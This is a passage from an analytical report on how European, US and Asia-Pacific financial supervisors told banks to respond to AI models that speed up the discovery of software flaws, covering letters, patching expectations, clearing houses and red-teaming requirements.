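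The ECB's annual review of banks was less reassuring about their preparations. It found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, Walker (2026) reported on 20 November in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The review came out less than three weeks after the deadline, so it can hardly reflect anything the banks did under their plans. A deficiency can be minor, so the share of poor scores is more worrying than the 92% figure. The poor scores seem inconsistent with the ECB's view that euro-area banks generally have strong cyber security. One explanation is that banks are well protected compared with other industries, as Elderson claimed, but still fall short of what their supervisor wants. The overall assessment of the banking sector did not change, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, so weak technology had not outweighed banks' healthy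 capital and profits.

The European Banking Authority found in its autumn report that banks were using AI, including frontier models, to look for weaknesses in their own systems, Cyprus Mail reported. The authority cautioned that the benefits depend on good governance and human oversight, and that the same tools can increase banks' reliance on outside providers.

By the start of December, officials were describing the danger in stronger terms than in July. Francesco Mazzaferro, who heads the ESRB's secretariat, told the Paris event that systemic cyber risk was now "the systemic risk number one for the entire financial system", according to CNA. The French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa had recently said that hackers had stolen around €100 million from it, which CNA called a rare case of criminals stealing from a bank. The theft shows that a European bank's defences can fail at considerable cost,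 but CNA did not link it to AI, so it is not evidence of AI-enabled attacks on banks.

The ECB was also preparing a second letter, which Buch had promised in July, about quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, relaying the Financial Times, reported in early December that the ECB intends to ask large banks to replace vulnerable encryption sooner and to report on their progress, partly because AI may speed up the discovery of weaknesses in the systems that protect their data. Only 8% of 85 EU banks in a European Banking Authority survey had a roadmap for the change. Boston Consulting Group estimated that a hurried transition could cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion, about twice as much as a gradual one. The work also competes for security staff's time with the patching that the ECB asked for in July.

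Critics said on 3 December that the authorities were responding too slowly. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for them to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Quick answers are attractive because new models appear every few months, while the ECB's process runs from a letter in July to plans in October and shared lessons some time later. But hasty instructions to 110 banks could cause the same kind of simultaneous failure as a hasty update. The complaint about technology companies is harder for the ECB to answer, because it asked for action plans from banks and not from their suppliers.

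## What have US authorities told banks?

US federal authorities have warned banks about frontier AI and offered help, but they have issued nothing like the ECB's letter with its October deadline. The most detailed written advice has come from a state regulator, the New York Department of Financial Services. The main federal texts are a speech and congressional testimony by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, and an executive order that created a clearing house for software flaws.

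### Bowman's speech and testimony

Bowman spoke on 27 April at a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Fed published the speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), on 1 May. She said Mythos speeds up the detection of vulnerabilities, which helps firms fix their own weaknesses but would also help a malicious user find and exploit them. She did not estimate how likely such attacks were. She said supervisors would keep working out their approach as they learned more about Mythos and the models due in the following months.

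Most of the speech was about banks' own use of AI, where Bowman wants fewer obstacles. She said supervisory guidance should let each bank develop and manage AI in a way that fits its structure, business and culture. On 17 April, the Fed and two other federal bank regulators had replaced their guidance on checking the models that banks rely on. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published the new version as *Model Risk Management* (2026). Bowman said it does not apply to generative or agentic AI, which banks should manage through their other risk controls. A bank that wants an AI agent to search its code for flaws can therefore skip one set of checks, but this guidance won't help it keep the agent under control.

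Bowman said that "banks of all sizes" were worried about access to Mythos. Several of the largest banks soon had the model, but community banks were unlikely to get it. She promised that regulators would keep banks informed of the risks. That information is useful to small banks but does not help them find their own flaws.

On 4 June she told the House Financial Services Committee that frontier models had "dramatically accelerated" the discovery of flaws in banks' systems and other critical infrastructure. This was stronger than her April statement because it described something already happening. The subject took up one paragraph of her testimony, *Supervision and regulation* (2026), which dealt mostly with capital rules, community banks and lighter supervision. She called for cooperation between public and private bodies, continuous monitoring and "agile" supervision, but set no deadline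 or target.

Bowman's wider reforms could affect how hard examiners press banks on security. The Fed had reviewed its outstanding "matters requiring attention", which are formal notices telling a bank to fix something. Bowman said that many of them cited faulty procedures or paperwork that did not threaten the bank's soundness, and that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. An incomplete software inventory could be classed as a paperwork problem, but it can leave a bank unable to tell which of its systems contain a component with a newly announced flaw. If examiners treat such gaps as minor, banks will feel less pressure to close them. The reforms could also free security staff from answering trivial findings, much as the ECB hoped to do by postponing its questionnaire. Bowman did not say how the Fed would classify slow patching.

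In July Bowman asked for lighter oversight of smaller institutions that use AI, as InvestmentNews reported in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026). She argued that regulators should not apply rules designed for large, complex uses of AI to every firm. Lighter oversight would make it easier for a small bank to adopt AI for defence, but the bank would be no less attractive to attackers. An AI tool that can change a bank's systems needs close control whatever the bank's size.

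### The executive order and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Two of its provisions bear directly on banks. One gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools and, "where appropriate", the most capable AI models. The order lists community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities as examples. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reported that community banks welcomed this. The headline goes further than the order, in which Trump told officials to facilitate access but did not guarantee it or provide any funding.

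The other provision gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, working with the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House (2026) announced its launch, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Its tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate work, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

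If 200 banks separately use the same model to scan the same open-source library, and each finds the same 30 flaws, the library's volunteer maintainers receive 6,000 reports and have to work out that they describe 30 problems. A clearing house can assign the scan to one participant, check the results and pass on 30 reports, ranked by urgency. It could also help with the weak incentive Aldasoro and colleagues identified, since no single bank has much reason to pay for a search that benefits all the others.

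Each of the 200 banks must still install the patches, and Gold Eagle does not shorten that work. If it finds more flaws, banks will have more patches to install, at least for a while. Its rankings may help banks decide which to install first, particularly small banks that have nobody to make that judgement.

Participation is voluntary, and the White House said Gold Eagle relies on agencies' existing powers and resources. Companies may have reasons to hold back. A central list of unpatched flaws is a tempting target for spies. Unpatched flaws can also be useful to the NSA in collecting foreign intelligence, and the order does not specify how soon the agencies must tell a software maker about a flaw they have confirmed. Two weeks after the launch, Mayer Brown (2026) still considered key questions about the initiative unanswered.

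Bessent said at the launch that the Treasury was working with the private sector to protect financial institutions. But Gold Eagle serves all critical infrastructure, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement was not directed specifically at finance, while advising banks and payment companies to follow it closely. The White House said the clearing house had already begun to take in and rank flaws, but did not say how many there were or whether any affected banks.

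### Why the order avoids licensing

The order also invites AI developers to cooperate. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A bank chosen as a partner would get a head start on attackers, while other banks would benefit only indirectly, when others find and fix flaws in software they use.

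Under Trump's order, these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. He gives his reason in the opening section, where he attributes American leadership in AI to a refusal to burden developers with regulation. There is also a security argument against licensing, which could delay models that defenders need as well as those that attackers might misuse. The weakness is that the order gives officials no way to make a developer cooperate. They have other powers, though, and ten days after the order the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

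The American Bankers Association supported the order, and its president, Rob Nichols, called it a constructive step (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Banks had reason to like it, since it provides them help without imposing requirements on them.

### New York's two letters

The New York Department of Financial Services published two letters on 21 May. One sets out measures that firms should consider in a "heightened threat environment". Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the department defines this as a period when cyber risks are significantly elevated and likely to affect a firm's systems, private information or operations. The cause may be a war or other geopolitical event, or a change in technology. The other letter treats frontier AI as such a change.

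The first letter lists 20 measures. The table follows the summaries in Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters on Responding to a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*, and it explains what each measure is for.

| Aim | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the attack surface | Quickly fix flaws that attackers are known to use, above all on internet-facing systems | Close the entry points already under attack |
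| | Switch off unused ports and protocols | Leave fewer services for an intruder to probe |
| | Control access to the network and divide it into segments | Stop an intruder in one part from reaching the rest |
| | Check how cloud applications are configured | Avoid exposing data through a wrong setting |
| | Restrict and check inputs before a system acts on them | Stop attackers from hiding commands in ordinary data |
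| | Follow secure programming practices | Keep flaws, passwords and encryption keys out of the firm's own code |
| | Use login checks that resist phishing, such as hardware tokens | Make a stolen password useless by itself |
| | Review who has privileged access | Leave fewer powerful accounts to steal |
| | Verify identity strictly before changing someone's login method | Stop a caller from persuading the help desk to register the attacker's phone |
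| Detect threats | Keep tools for preventing and detecting intrusions up to date and properly deployed | Catch known methods of attack |
| | Record activity and follow up anything unusual | Notice, for example, a login from an unexpected region |
| | Monitor the behaviour of third-party code and applications | Spot a compromised supplier or update |
| | Have staff review threat intelligence and deal with known signs of intrusion | Find attackers who are already inside |
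| | Warn all staff about current attack campaigns | Make deception harder |
| | Ask critical suppliers whether they know of the risk and are ready for disruption | Avoid learning of a supplier's weakness during an outage |
| Recover | Test that backups are intact and how long restoring them takes | Recover without paying a ransom |
| | Test incident and continuity plans against the specific threat | Find gaps before an attacker does |
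| | Plan what to tell staff, customers and suppliers in a long outage | Limit confusion and rumours |
| | Check that operational technology (systems that control equipment) can run when other systems fail | Keep essential functions going |
| | Monitor transactions, including in virtual currency, for breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules | Catch payments to banned groups |

Hardly any of this advice is specific to AI, but it fits the evidence on real intrusions better than advice on patching alone would, because phishing and stolen credentials together account for more breaches in finance than exploited vulnerabilities do. Hardware tokens and strict help-desk checks work whether or not a criminal uses AI to write messages or imitate voices.

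The second letter adds advice about frontier models. Firms should reconsider how they judge which vulnerabilities are critical, and whether they need to find and fix them faster. They should map their dependence on suppliers and work with critical suppliers on serious flaws. They should test AI-generated code, with human oversight, before using it in live systems, and make sure AI tools that repair flaws do not delete or damage code the firm needs. They should also check that their logging and alerts can cope with faster attacks.

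According to Greenberg Traurig, the AI letter refers firms to all of the first two groups of measures but to only one item in the third, on testing incident and continuity plans. It does not refer them to the measure on backups. This is an odd choice if the department expects attackers to break in more often, though firms that read both letters will still see the advice.

In May, the department described the models as not yet broadly available, but GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos in AISI's capture-the-flag tests, had been on public release for four weeks, with safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three weeks after the letters. These releases soon made "heightened" an awkward label. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS Issues Guidance in a Heightened Cybersecurity Environment* (2026) predicted that each new model would raise the threat level until the heightened environment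 became normal. The letters do not say when a heightened period ends, which matters for planning because a firm can work overtime for a few weeks, but a permanent change requires staff and budget.

### How binding is New York's advice?

Neither letter creates a new legal requirement, but both rest on Part 500, the state's binding cybersecurity regulation. Greenberg Traurig notes that the department tends to publish non-binding guidance that later becomes the benchmark in examinations and enforcement, and advises firms to record why they adopted or rejected each measure. For example, an examiner might ask a lender why it still takes 30 days to install patches. The lender would be in a reasonable position if it could show that it had reviewed the question, cut the time to three days for internet-facing systems and kept 30 days for isolated internal ones, but in a poor position if nobody had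 discussed the matter.

The department says some of its measures go beyond Part 500 but doesn't identify which, and this makes the judgement harder. Firms have to compare the two texts item by item to learn which measures the law already requires.

The letters apply to everyone who needs a licence from the department, including insurers, mortgage servicers, money transmitters and some banks. The advice also covers small firms exempt from parts of the regulation. The AI letter is addressed to chief information security officers, who know the subject best but often cannot approve the spending or service interruptions that faster patching requires. The ECB wrote to chief executives, who can approve both.

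New York's Department of Financial Services has little authority over the main banking businesses of firms such as Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, although some of their affiliates may need a state licence. Most of the largest American banks hold national charters, so the OCC is their primary supervisor.

### The other federal agencies

The OCC warned on 7 May, in its twice-yearly report on risks to banks, that AI makes attacks easier to launch and increases their speed, scale and sophistication. ProSight's *The OCC’s Two-Sided AI Warning for Banks* reports that the agency also listed faster discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities among several concerns, including fraud. According to Orrick (2026), the OCC thought banks with multifactor authentication, timely patching and AI-assisted monitoring would be better able to cope. The agency did not define "timely" in days. Goodwin's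 *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes the report as a sign that more formal guidance on AI was coming.

The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), sent to Congress in June, lists federal rules that supervisors can already enforce. One requires banks to have an information security programme that protects customer information against "any anticipated threats". Official warnings about AI may have made this duty more demanding without changing its wording, as happened with the UK's "severe but plausible" test.

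The rules also require a bank to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has suffered a serious computer-security incident, even if the intrusion began days earlier. Technology suppliers must alert the banks they serve as soon as possible when an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, their services for four hours or more. These alerts could help other banks react when attackers hit a shared supplier, but the rule does not require anyone to patch sooner. The OCC can also examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, often jointly with the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), so federal supervisors have some direct power over shared technology.

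No federal agency appears to have set a deadline for patching or published a written expectation specific to attacks that use frontier AI. Crisanto and colleagues' September survey of official responses lists only Bowman's speech and testimony from US financial authorities. It has no entry for the FDIC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. These agencies may still have made statements, because the survey covers only selected authorities and also omits the OCC's May report.

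The other agency heads who testified with Bowman on 4 June emphasised different matters. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who runs the OCC, said its job was to "facilitate, not stymie, responsible innovation", Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters. FDIC chair Travis Hill described the new law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) as a top priority. According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Push Stablecoin Rules While Warning on AI Risks*, Bowman gave the clearest warning about AI.

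The federal approach spares banks from rushing to patch their systems by an arbitrary date. It also leaves a bank's security chief with no official text to show a board that is reluctant to spend. The largest banks had been told in person, but most of the banks that lack such a text are small. Of the 961 banks under the OCC, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets.

### Should regulators brief a few banks in private?

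There is no public record of what Bessent and Powell asked of the chief executives at the April meeting at the Treasury. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's candidate at Cornell Law School, criticised the lack of a record, though not the meeting itself, in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He argues that an unwritten official warning still has legal consequences, which courts may have to settle without knowing what the officials said.

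He gives three examples. Under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, directors must try in good faith to maintain a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and must act on red flags. No court has decided whether a personal warning from the Treasury Secretary and the Fed chair counts as a red flag. Under a 2023 SEC rule, listed companies must disclose material cyber risks, and a bank's lawyers cannot easily judge whether its disclosures are adequate without knowing what its chief executive heard. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies whose security is unreasonable given what they knew.

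The first two examples are stronger than the third. The law exempts banks from the Federal Trade Commission's authority, although bank regulators can enforce the same standard against them. Shareholders rarely win cases against directors for poor oversight, because they must prove bad faith. The more likely problem is confusion, as banks and their lawyers guess what regulators wanted.

There is some evidence of that guessing. On 15 April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), had to rely on news reports to explain the purpose of the meeting. It advised companies to improve patching, supplier checks, access controls and detection, and acknowledged that none of this was new. Authorities elsewhere later published similar advice, so the lack of a record may have done little harm here. It is harder to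 tell whether banks now have to use models like Mythos themselves. Thomas Vartanian, who had judged Mythos to be more than marketing, told Kutler and Weldon that banks would have to determine whether they need such a tool to meet the legal standard of care, a question that a written summary of the meeting could have answered.

Shah proposes that the federal agencies issue joint guidance on when such meetings are warranted and which institutions must send their chief executives. Under the guidance, the agencies would have to give attendees a confidential written summary, and each institution would have to pass it to its board's risk committee and document its response. He compares the proposal with the 36-hour reporting rule, which the agencies adopted in 2021 after years of informal practice.

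One argument for unwritten briefings is speed. Officials met the bankers on the day Anthropic announced the model, which would have been difficult if they had first had to agree on a text. Bowman called this type of discussion "extremely beneficial" to protecting the banking system. Officials can also speak more freely about suspected weaknesses when nobody is taking notes, and a public warning might have unsettled depositors before anyone knew how serious the danger was. Starting with the largest banks is also defensible, because the failure of one would do the most damage.

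Shah acknowledges the further argument that written records can surface in lawsuits, set informal precedents and limit what supervisors can do later. He replies that the agencies have already lost much of their freedom to act, since each bank's lawyers are now writing their own version of what the meeting required. His proposal addresses the concern about secrecy fairly well, because existing law lets supervisors keep such documents confidential. It need not cause delay either, because the summary can be written after the meeting.

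It would do much less for smaller banks. Shah's minimum list covers the largest banks, other firms the oversight council has designated as systemically important, and major energy and healthcare organisations. A community bank would receive no summary, although it may run the same software with fewer people to protect it.

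## What have authorities in Asia-Pacific, Canada and South Africa told firms?

Within two months of the Mythos announcement, financial supervisors in Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and South Africa had written to the firms they oversee. Most told firms to apply existing rules faster. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) went further in July by requiring key firms to test their own systems with AI-assisted attacks.

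### Australia's two letters

On 30 April, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. It based the letter on its late-2025 review of how a group of large firms used AI. The letter is therefore mostly about firms' own AI tools, with one paragraph on the threat from models such as Mythos (APRA, 2026).

APRA's review found that firms were already using AI to look for weaknesses in their systems but struggled to fix them as quickly as they found them. Their patching timetables did not consistently keep up with the faster threat. British firms reported similar problems to the FCA in September 2026. APRA's review suggests that firms were struggling with repairs before most of them could use the strongest models.

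APRA also found that firms had not adapted their access controls to AI agents. Such controls are usually designed for accounts that belong to people, who have managers and job descriptions and eventually leave. An AI agent that repairs code also needs an account, perhaps one that can change live systems, and an attacker who takes over that account can do whatever the agent could. Some staff were using AI tools their firm had not approved, and many firms relied on written policies or checks after the fact instead of blocking the tools.

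Many boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and did not yet know enough about AI to challenge their managers. Auditors used samples and one-off checks, which suit software that stays the same between releases. If a supplier changes the model behind an AI security tool in April, an audit from March no longer describes the tool the firm is running. APRA wants firms to keep monitoring such tools after they go into use.

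APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". It already has two binding standards, CPS 234 on information security and CPS 230 on operational risk, and it expects firms to keep their controls effective as threats change. It also warned that it would supervise firms more strictly, and take enforcement action where appropriate, if they failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

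The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the conduct regulator, followed on 8 May with an open letter to the firms it licenses and their directors. ASIC (2026) told them not to "wait for perfect clarity" about the new models and listed twelve steps to take now. Most are standard advice, such as limiting access, reducing exposure to untrusted networks and rehearsing incident response. A less common step is to check whether decision-making takes account of the "cumulative impact of interrelated vulnerabilities".

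Suppose a bank's help desk resets passwords after a weak identity check, an old test account still has administrator rights, and a payment server sits on the same network as the office computers. Three teams each judge their own weakness minor and accept it. Together, these weaknesses give a persuasive caller a route to the payment server, but nobody at the bank is responsible for reviewing all three. Such weaknesses were less dangerous when few attackers had the skill to combine them.

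ASIC acknowledged that daily patching may make it harder to identify, test and approve critical updates, and asked firms to review their procedures with that in mind. It did not set a deadline for installing patches.

ASIC described its steps as "not new expectations". It had already taken the investment firm FIIG Securities to court over poor cyber security, and earlier in 2026 the court ordered FIIG to pay 2.5 million Australian dollars. ASIC cites the judgment for the principle that cyber risk management must be demonstrably effective and proportionate to the business. Like the UK's joint statement, the open letter is not itself binding, but ASIC can still sue firms over poor cyber security, as it did FIIG. ASIC also told firms to table the letter at their board and risk committees, so the minutes should show whether the directors discussed it.

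### Patching at machine speed

APRA spoke more urgently on 24 June, when APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey said in a speech called *Fighting fire with fire* that it was confident frontier AI was a "paradigm shift". She based this on the judgements of security agencies, not on tests by APRA itself. That week the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) had issued a joint statement that included the line "The timeline is not years, it is months."

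McCarthy Hockey said that patching would have to work at machine speed, which only machines could achieve. She cited a World Economic Forum paper in which 77% of organisations said they used AI in cyber security and almost nine in ten reported gains in efficiency. These figures are weak support for her goal, because using AI in cyber security can mean filtering suspicious emails, which is much less demanding than repairing a bank's core systems.

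The goal is also hard to reconcile with APRA's finding in April that the speed and volume of AI-assisted programming were already straining firms' controls over software changes. Writing a patch in five minutes does not shorten a two-day test, and a tool that writes ten patches a day instead of one gives testers ten times as much work. McCarthy Hockey did not explain how firms should keep those controls working at machine speed.

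She also told firms not to wait for the newest models or assume that access to them makes a firm resilient. Earlier in June, Anthropic had given selected organisations outside the US, including some in Australia, access to its most advanced model. Days later, a US order cut off foreign users. APRA calls the danger of losing a model in this way "sovereign access risk" and wants boards to know what they would use instead. Its review found that few firms had tested a plan for replacing a critical AI supplier.

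McCarthy Hockey expected the largest Australian institutions to get early access to new models, and expected them to share what they learned with competitors and suppliers, though she cited no rule requiring them to share. Large banks have a reason to cooperate, since an intruder who gets into a small lender may be able to reach bigger ones through its connections. Some of the largest institutions had already offered technical help to smaller companies.

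### Nine roundtables and a checklist

In June and July the two Australian regulators held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, including suppliers they do not regulate. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), published in August, summarises the discussions. Many participants said that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had made their boards pay attention. They thought that uncertainty about who can make decisions could do as much damage in an attack as weak technical controls.

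An appendix suggests questions for boards and the evidence that would answer them. The table gives a selection.

| Area | Questions for the board | Evidence that the firm is prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Has the firm already decided who can shut systems down, which to restore first and what to tell customers? Has it tested those decisions under pressure? | Clear authority, crisis exercises, and signs that frontier AI has changed investment or risk appetite |
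| Basic security | Can the firm find and fix critical flaws quickly enough? Has it tested recovery against faster attacks? | Tested backups, strong identity controls, and repairs "within acceptable timeframes" |
| Shared suppliers | Which suppliers support critical operations, and what happens if a common one fails? | Maps of dependencies and tested fallbacks |
| Cooperation | Does the firm contribute to work on shared risks, and do legal concerns get in the way? | Participation in joint exercises and information-sharing |

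The advice on decision-making is the most specific. APRA and ASIC say a firm should treat it as a priority gap if it would be debating key decisions for the first time during an incident. A board can check this in one meeting, without knowing anything about AI. The advice on repairs is harder to apply because the regulators do not define an acceptable timeframe, so each board must choose its own.

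Participants reported growing interest in defensive AI but said there were still few well-governed tools that worked at scale and produced measurable results. This is less encouraging than McCarthy Hockey's claim in June that nothing would find and patch flaws faster than AI. Both can be right, since a tool may be very fast in a trial and still not be ready for use across a whole bank.

Competition law may restrict cooperation between competitors, such as an agreement among several banks on the security terms they will demand from a cloud provider. The regulators therefore direct firms to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which can grant exemptions and took part in the roundtables.

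The report shows what a broad group of firms worried about, but not how many had fixed anything. The regulators wrote that the industry needed to move from awareness to action. In the accompanying release, ASIC commissioner Simone Constant said attackers are using frontier models to exploit flaws that might once have taken a team of professionals months to find. She gave no example, and her statement goes further than the published investigations, which mostly found attackers using AI for familiar methods.

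### Singapore moves from advice to a requirement

Singapore's government described Mythos more calmly. On 5 May Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state for digital development and information, told Parliament that its abilities were "part of a continuum rather than a step change" (MDDI, 2026). He said that GPT-5.5 was already comparable and more widely available, and that open-source models would probably catch up within months. He saw AI as amplifying an existing systemic risk rather than creating a new kind.

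AISI's results support Tan on GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos in capture-the-flag tests. They fit less well with the idea of a continuum, since both models substantially exceeded the earlier trend. The government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did, so it relied on published evaluations, intelligence about threats and its contacts with AI developers. Anthropic widened access in June, and an incomplete list of the new countries from Crisanto and colleagues includes Australia, Canada and Japan but not Singapore.

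Tan added that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous AI agents run a whole campaign, but that it was a matter of time. The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed came close, but people still stepped in at key moments.

By then MAS, the central bank and financial supervisor, had brought together the chief executives of the major financial institutions. They discussed the threat from AI-enabled attacks, according to *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026). The ministry said the meeting was also meant to produce collective action on resilience. Neither account gives the date, the participants or anything MAS asked of them.

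On the day Tan spoke, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure. David Koh, the commissioner of cybersecurity, warned that the assumptions behind their controls and incident plans "may no longer be valid". He expected each board to commission a review covering risk assessments, knowledge of critical systems and suppliers, the speed of repairs and response, the firm's use of AI, and the scope for using AI in defence. The agency has legal powers to direct these owners and enforce its directions.

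MAS has increased its demands on firms in stages, according to a speech its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, gave on 28 July (Chia, 2026, *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*, published by the BIS). In April it issued an advisory that asked firms to install patches sooner and to use AI for secure programming, finding vulnerabilities and testing security. On 1 July it introduced a "new requirement" for key firms to carry out AI-assisted red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, on their critical internet-facing systems. The testers must use advanced models to look for ways to disrupt critical services or reach sensitive customer data.

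Like the UK's CBEST tests, these exercises target a bank's own systems, so they could produce evidence that the laboratory tests lack. MAS plans to share the lessons with the rest of the industry, though Chia did not say whether it would publish them. A test of internet-facing systems would not cover intruders who get in through a supplier or with a stolen password. A bank without controlled access may also have to use a model that refuses some of the attacks a criminal would try, so a good result would be only mildly reassuring.

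Crisanto and colleagues list only a taskforce for Singapore in their survey of official responses, omitting the July requirement. That requirement is an exception to their finding that authorities have generally reinforced existing frameworks without adding new obligations. Chia did not say what legal form the requirement takes or what happens to a firm that fails to comply.

Chia also said that MAS would "soon" tell key firms to submit comprehensive assessments and action plans, much as the ECB had done three weeks earlier, but he gave no deadline. The plans should cover a firm's ability to find and patch flaws on a large scale, test changes before making them, and restore critical systems after a disruption. He conceded that system owners worldwide, including Singapore's financial firms, were finding it very hard to make so many repairs promptly and robustly.

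Other MAS work helps banks cope when repairs come too late. Since August 2025, a stand-in service has let customers keep making contactless debit payments in shops, up to a limit, when their bank's system fails. MAS is discussing similar arrangements with the major banks for digital payments. It is also consulting on stronger technology risk rules, which would require sound practices for IT asset inventories, continuous monitoring, and backup and recovery.

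MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced the taskforce on 28 July, although it had been bringing its members together since May (MAS and ABS, 2026). It includes the three large local banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB), the stock exchange and two companies that run shared payment and banking services. Its job is to share experience of using AI in security, try out advanced tools and write guidance. The announcement lists no cloud provider or AI developer as a member, although Chia said the taskforce would work with outside AI and cyber security experts.

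On 7 October MAS published separate guidelines on AI risk. According to Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, they cover firms' own use of AI, including AI supplied by others. Firms have until October 2027 to meet some of the expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest. MAS introduced its red-teaming requirement less than three months after the Mythos announcement, so it was evidently willing to act much faster on attacks than on firms' own use of AI.

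### Hong Kong prepares for successful attacks

On 2 June, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) wrote to the chief executives of all the banks it supervises. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), Carmen Chu, HKMA's executive director for banking supervision, wrote that frontier models "could mark a step change", citing evidence from AI companies and research institutes. She was mainly concerned that the models could turn attacks into a commodity by reducing the need for human experts.

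Chu asked banks to review whether their defences, and those of their suppliers, would still be adequate against faster and larger attacks. She also asked them to check that they and the suppliers they depend on are ready to respond to a breach, which she expected to become more likely, and to run tests where appropriate. Finally, she asked them to look again at how they protect their data against attacks meant to destroy it. She set no deadline and did not ask banks to report back.

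The HKMA had already recommended that banks keep a secure tertiary data backup, an extra copy of their data beyond their ordinary backups, and it has now asked banks without one to reconsider that decision. Ransomware gangs often try to destroy a victim's backups before demanding money. If a bank's main systems and ordinary backups are connected to the same network, an attack can destroy both, while a well-isolated extra copy would survive. The extra copy does not protect against data theft, and if the intruder was inside for weeks before acting, the most recent copies may contain whatever the intruder planted.

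The HKMA is also developing a Cyber Resilience Testing Framework with the banks' association, with the aim of piloting it at selected institutions in late 2026. The framework is meant to test how well a bank responds to and recovers from a breach, whereas ordinary penetration tests check whether an intruder can get in. Testers might, for example, assume that an intruder already controls an administrator's account, then measure how long the bank takes to notice, cut off the intruder and restore payments from clean data.

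Such a test is useful even if regulators have misjudged the models. It can show, for example, that a bank would need four days to recover, even if nobody knows how often AI could break in. But a first run with a few institutions will reveal little about the rest.

The HKMA also set up a Task Force on A.I.-Driven Cyber Risks, in which authorities, financial firms, government departments and security experts exchange intelligence. One of its main aims is to reduce "information asymmetry" caused by fast developments in different jurisdictions. A bank whose foreign parent has used a frontier model to scan its software may know of flaws unknown to a local competitor. The task force is to share its main findings with the wider industry.

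Some Hong Kong banks also have statutory duties. Under the Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance, the HKMA can designate banks as operators of critical infrastructure and supervises how they organise their security and prevent attacks, while a separate commissioner oversees how they report and respond to incidents. A code of practice on how designated banks can comply took effect on the same day as the circular. In another circular, on operational resilience, HKMA (2026) asked banks for a clear, risk-based framework for how soon they fix each weakness, but left the timetable to them.

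The Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's securities regulator, issued its own circular on 2 June to brokers, other licensed firms and crypto trading platforms. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the advice as especially relevant to large retail brokers that offer electronic trading. In its press release, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission Urges Licensed Firms To Guard Against* (2026), the commission noted a double-digit increase in cyber attacks in Hong Kong in 2025, which predated the models it was warning about.

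### Japan, Canada and South Africa

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) supervises the country's banks, insurers and securities firms. At a press conference on 24 April, Katayama Satsuki, the minister for finance and financial services, said that the agency, the finance ministry and the Bank of Japan had held a liaison meeting with the industry. According to Crisanto and colleagues, she called for faster patching and better preparation for incidents. The FSA also launched a working group of financial firms, technology companies, government agencies and the central bank to reach a common understanding of the threat.

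On 22 May the FSA and the Bank of Japan jointly sent financial institutions a formal request to take "short-term measures" in response to frontier AI. A request is weaker than a rule, but these two authorities have unusual leverage when they act together, because the FSA can discipline banks and the Bank of Japan examines them and provides the accounts they use to pay one another. The phrase "short-term" suggests that the authorities expected to ask for more later.

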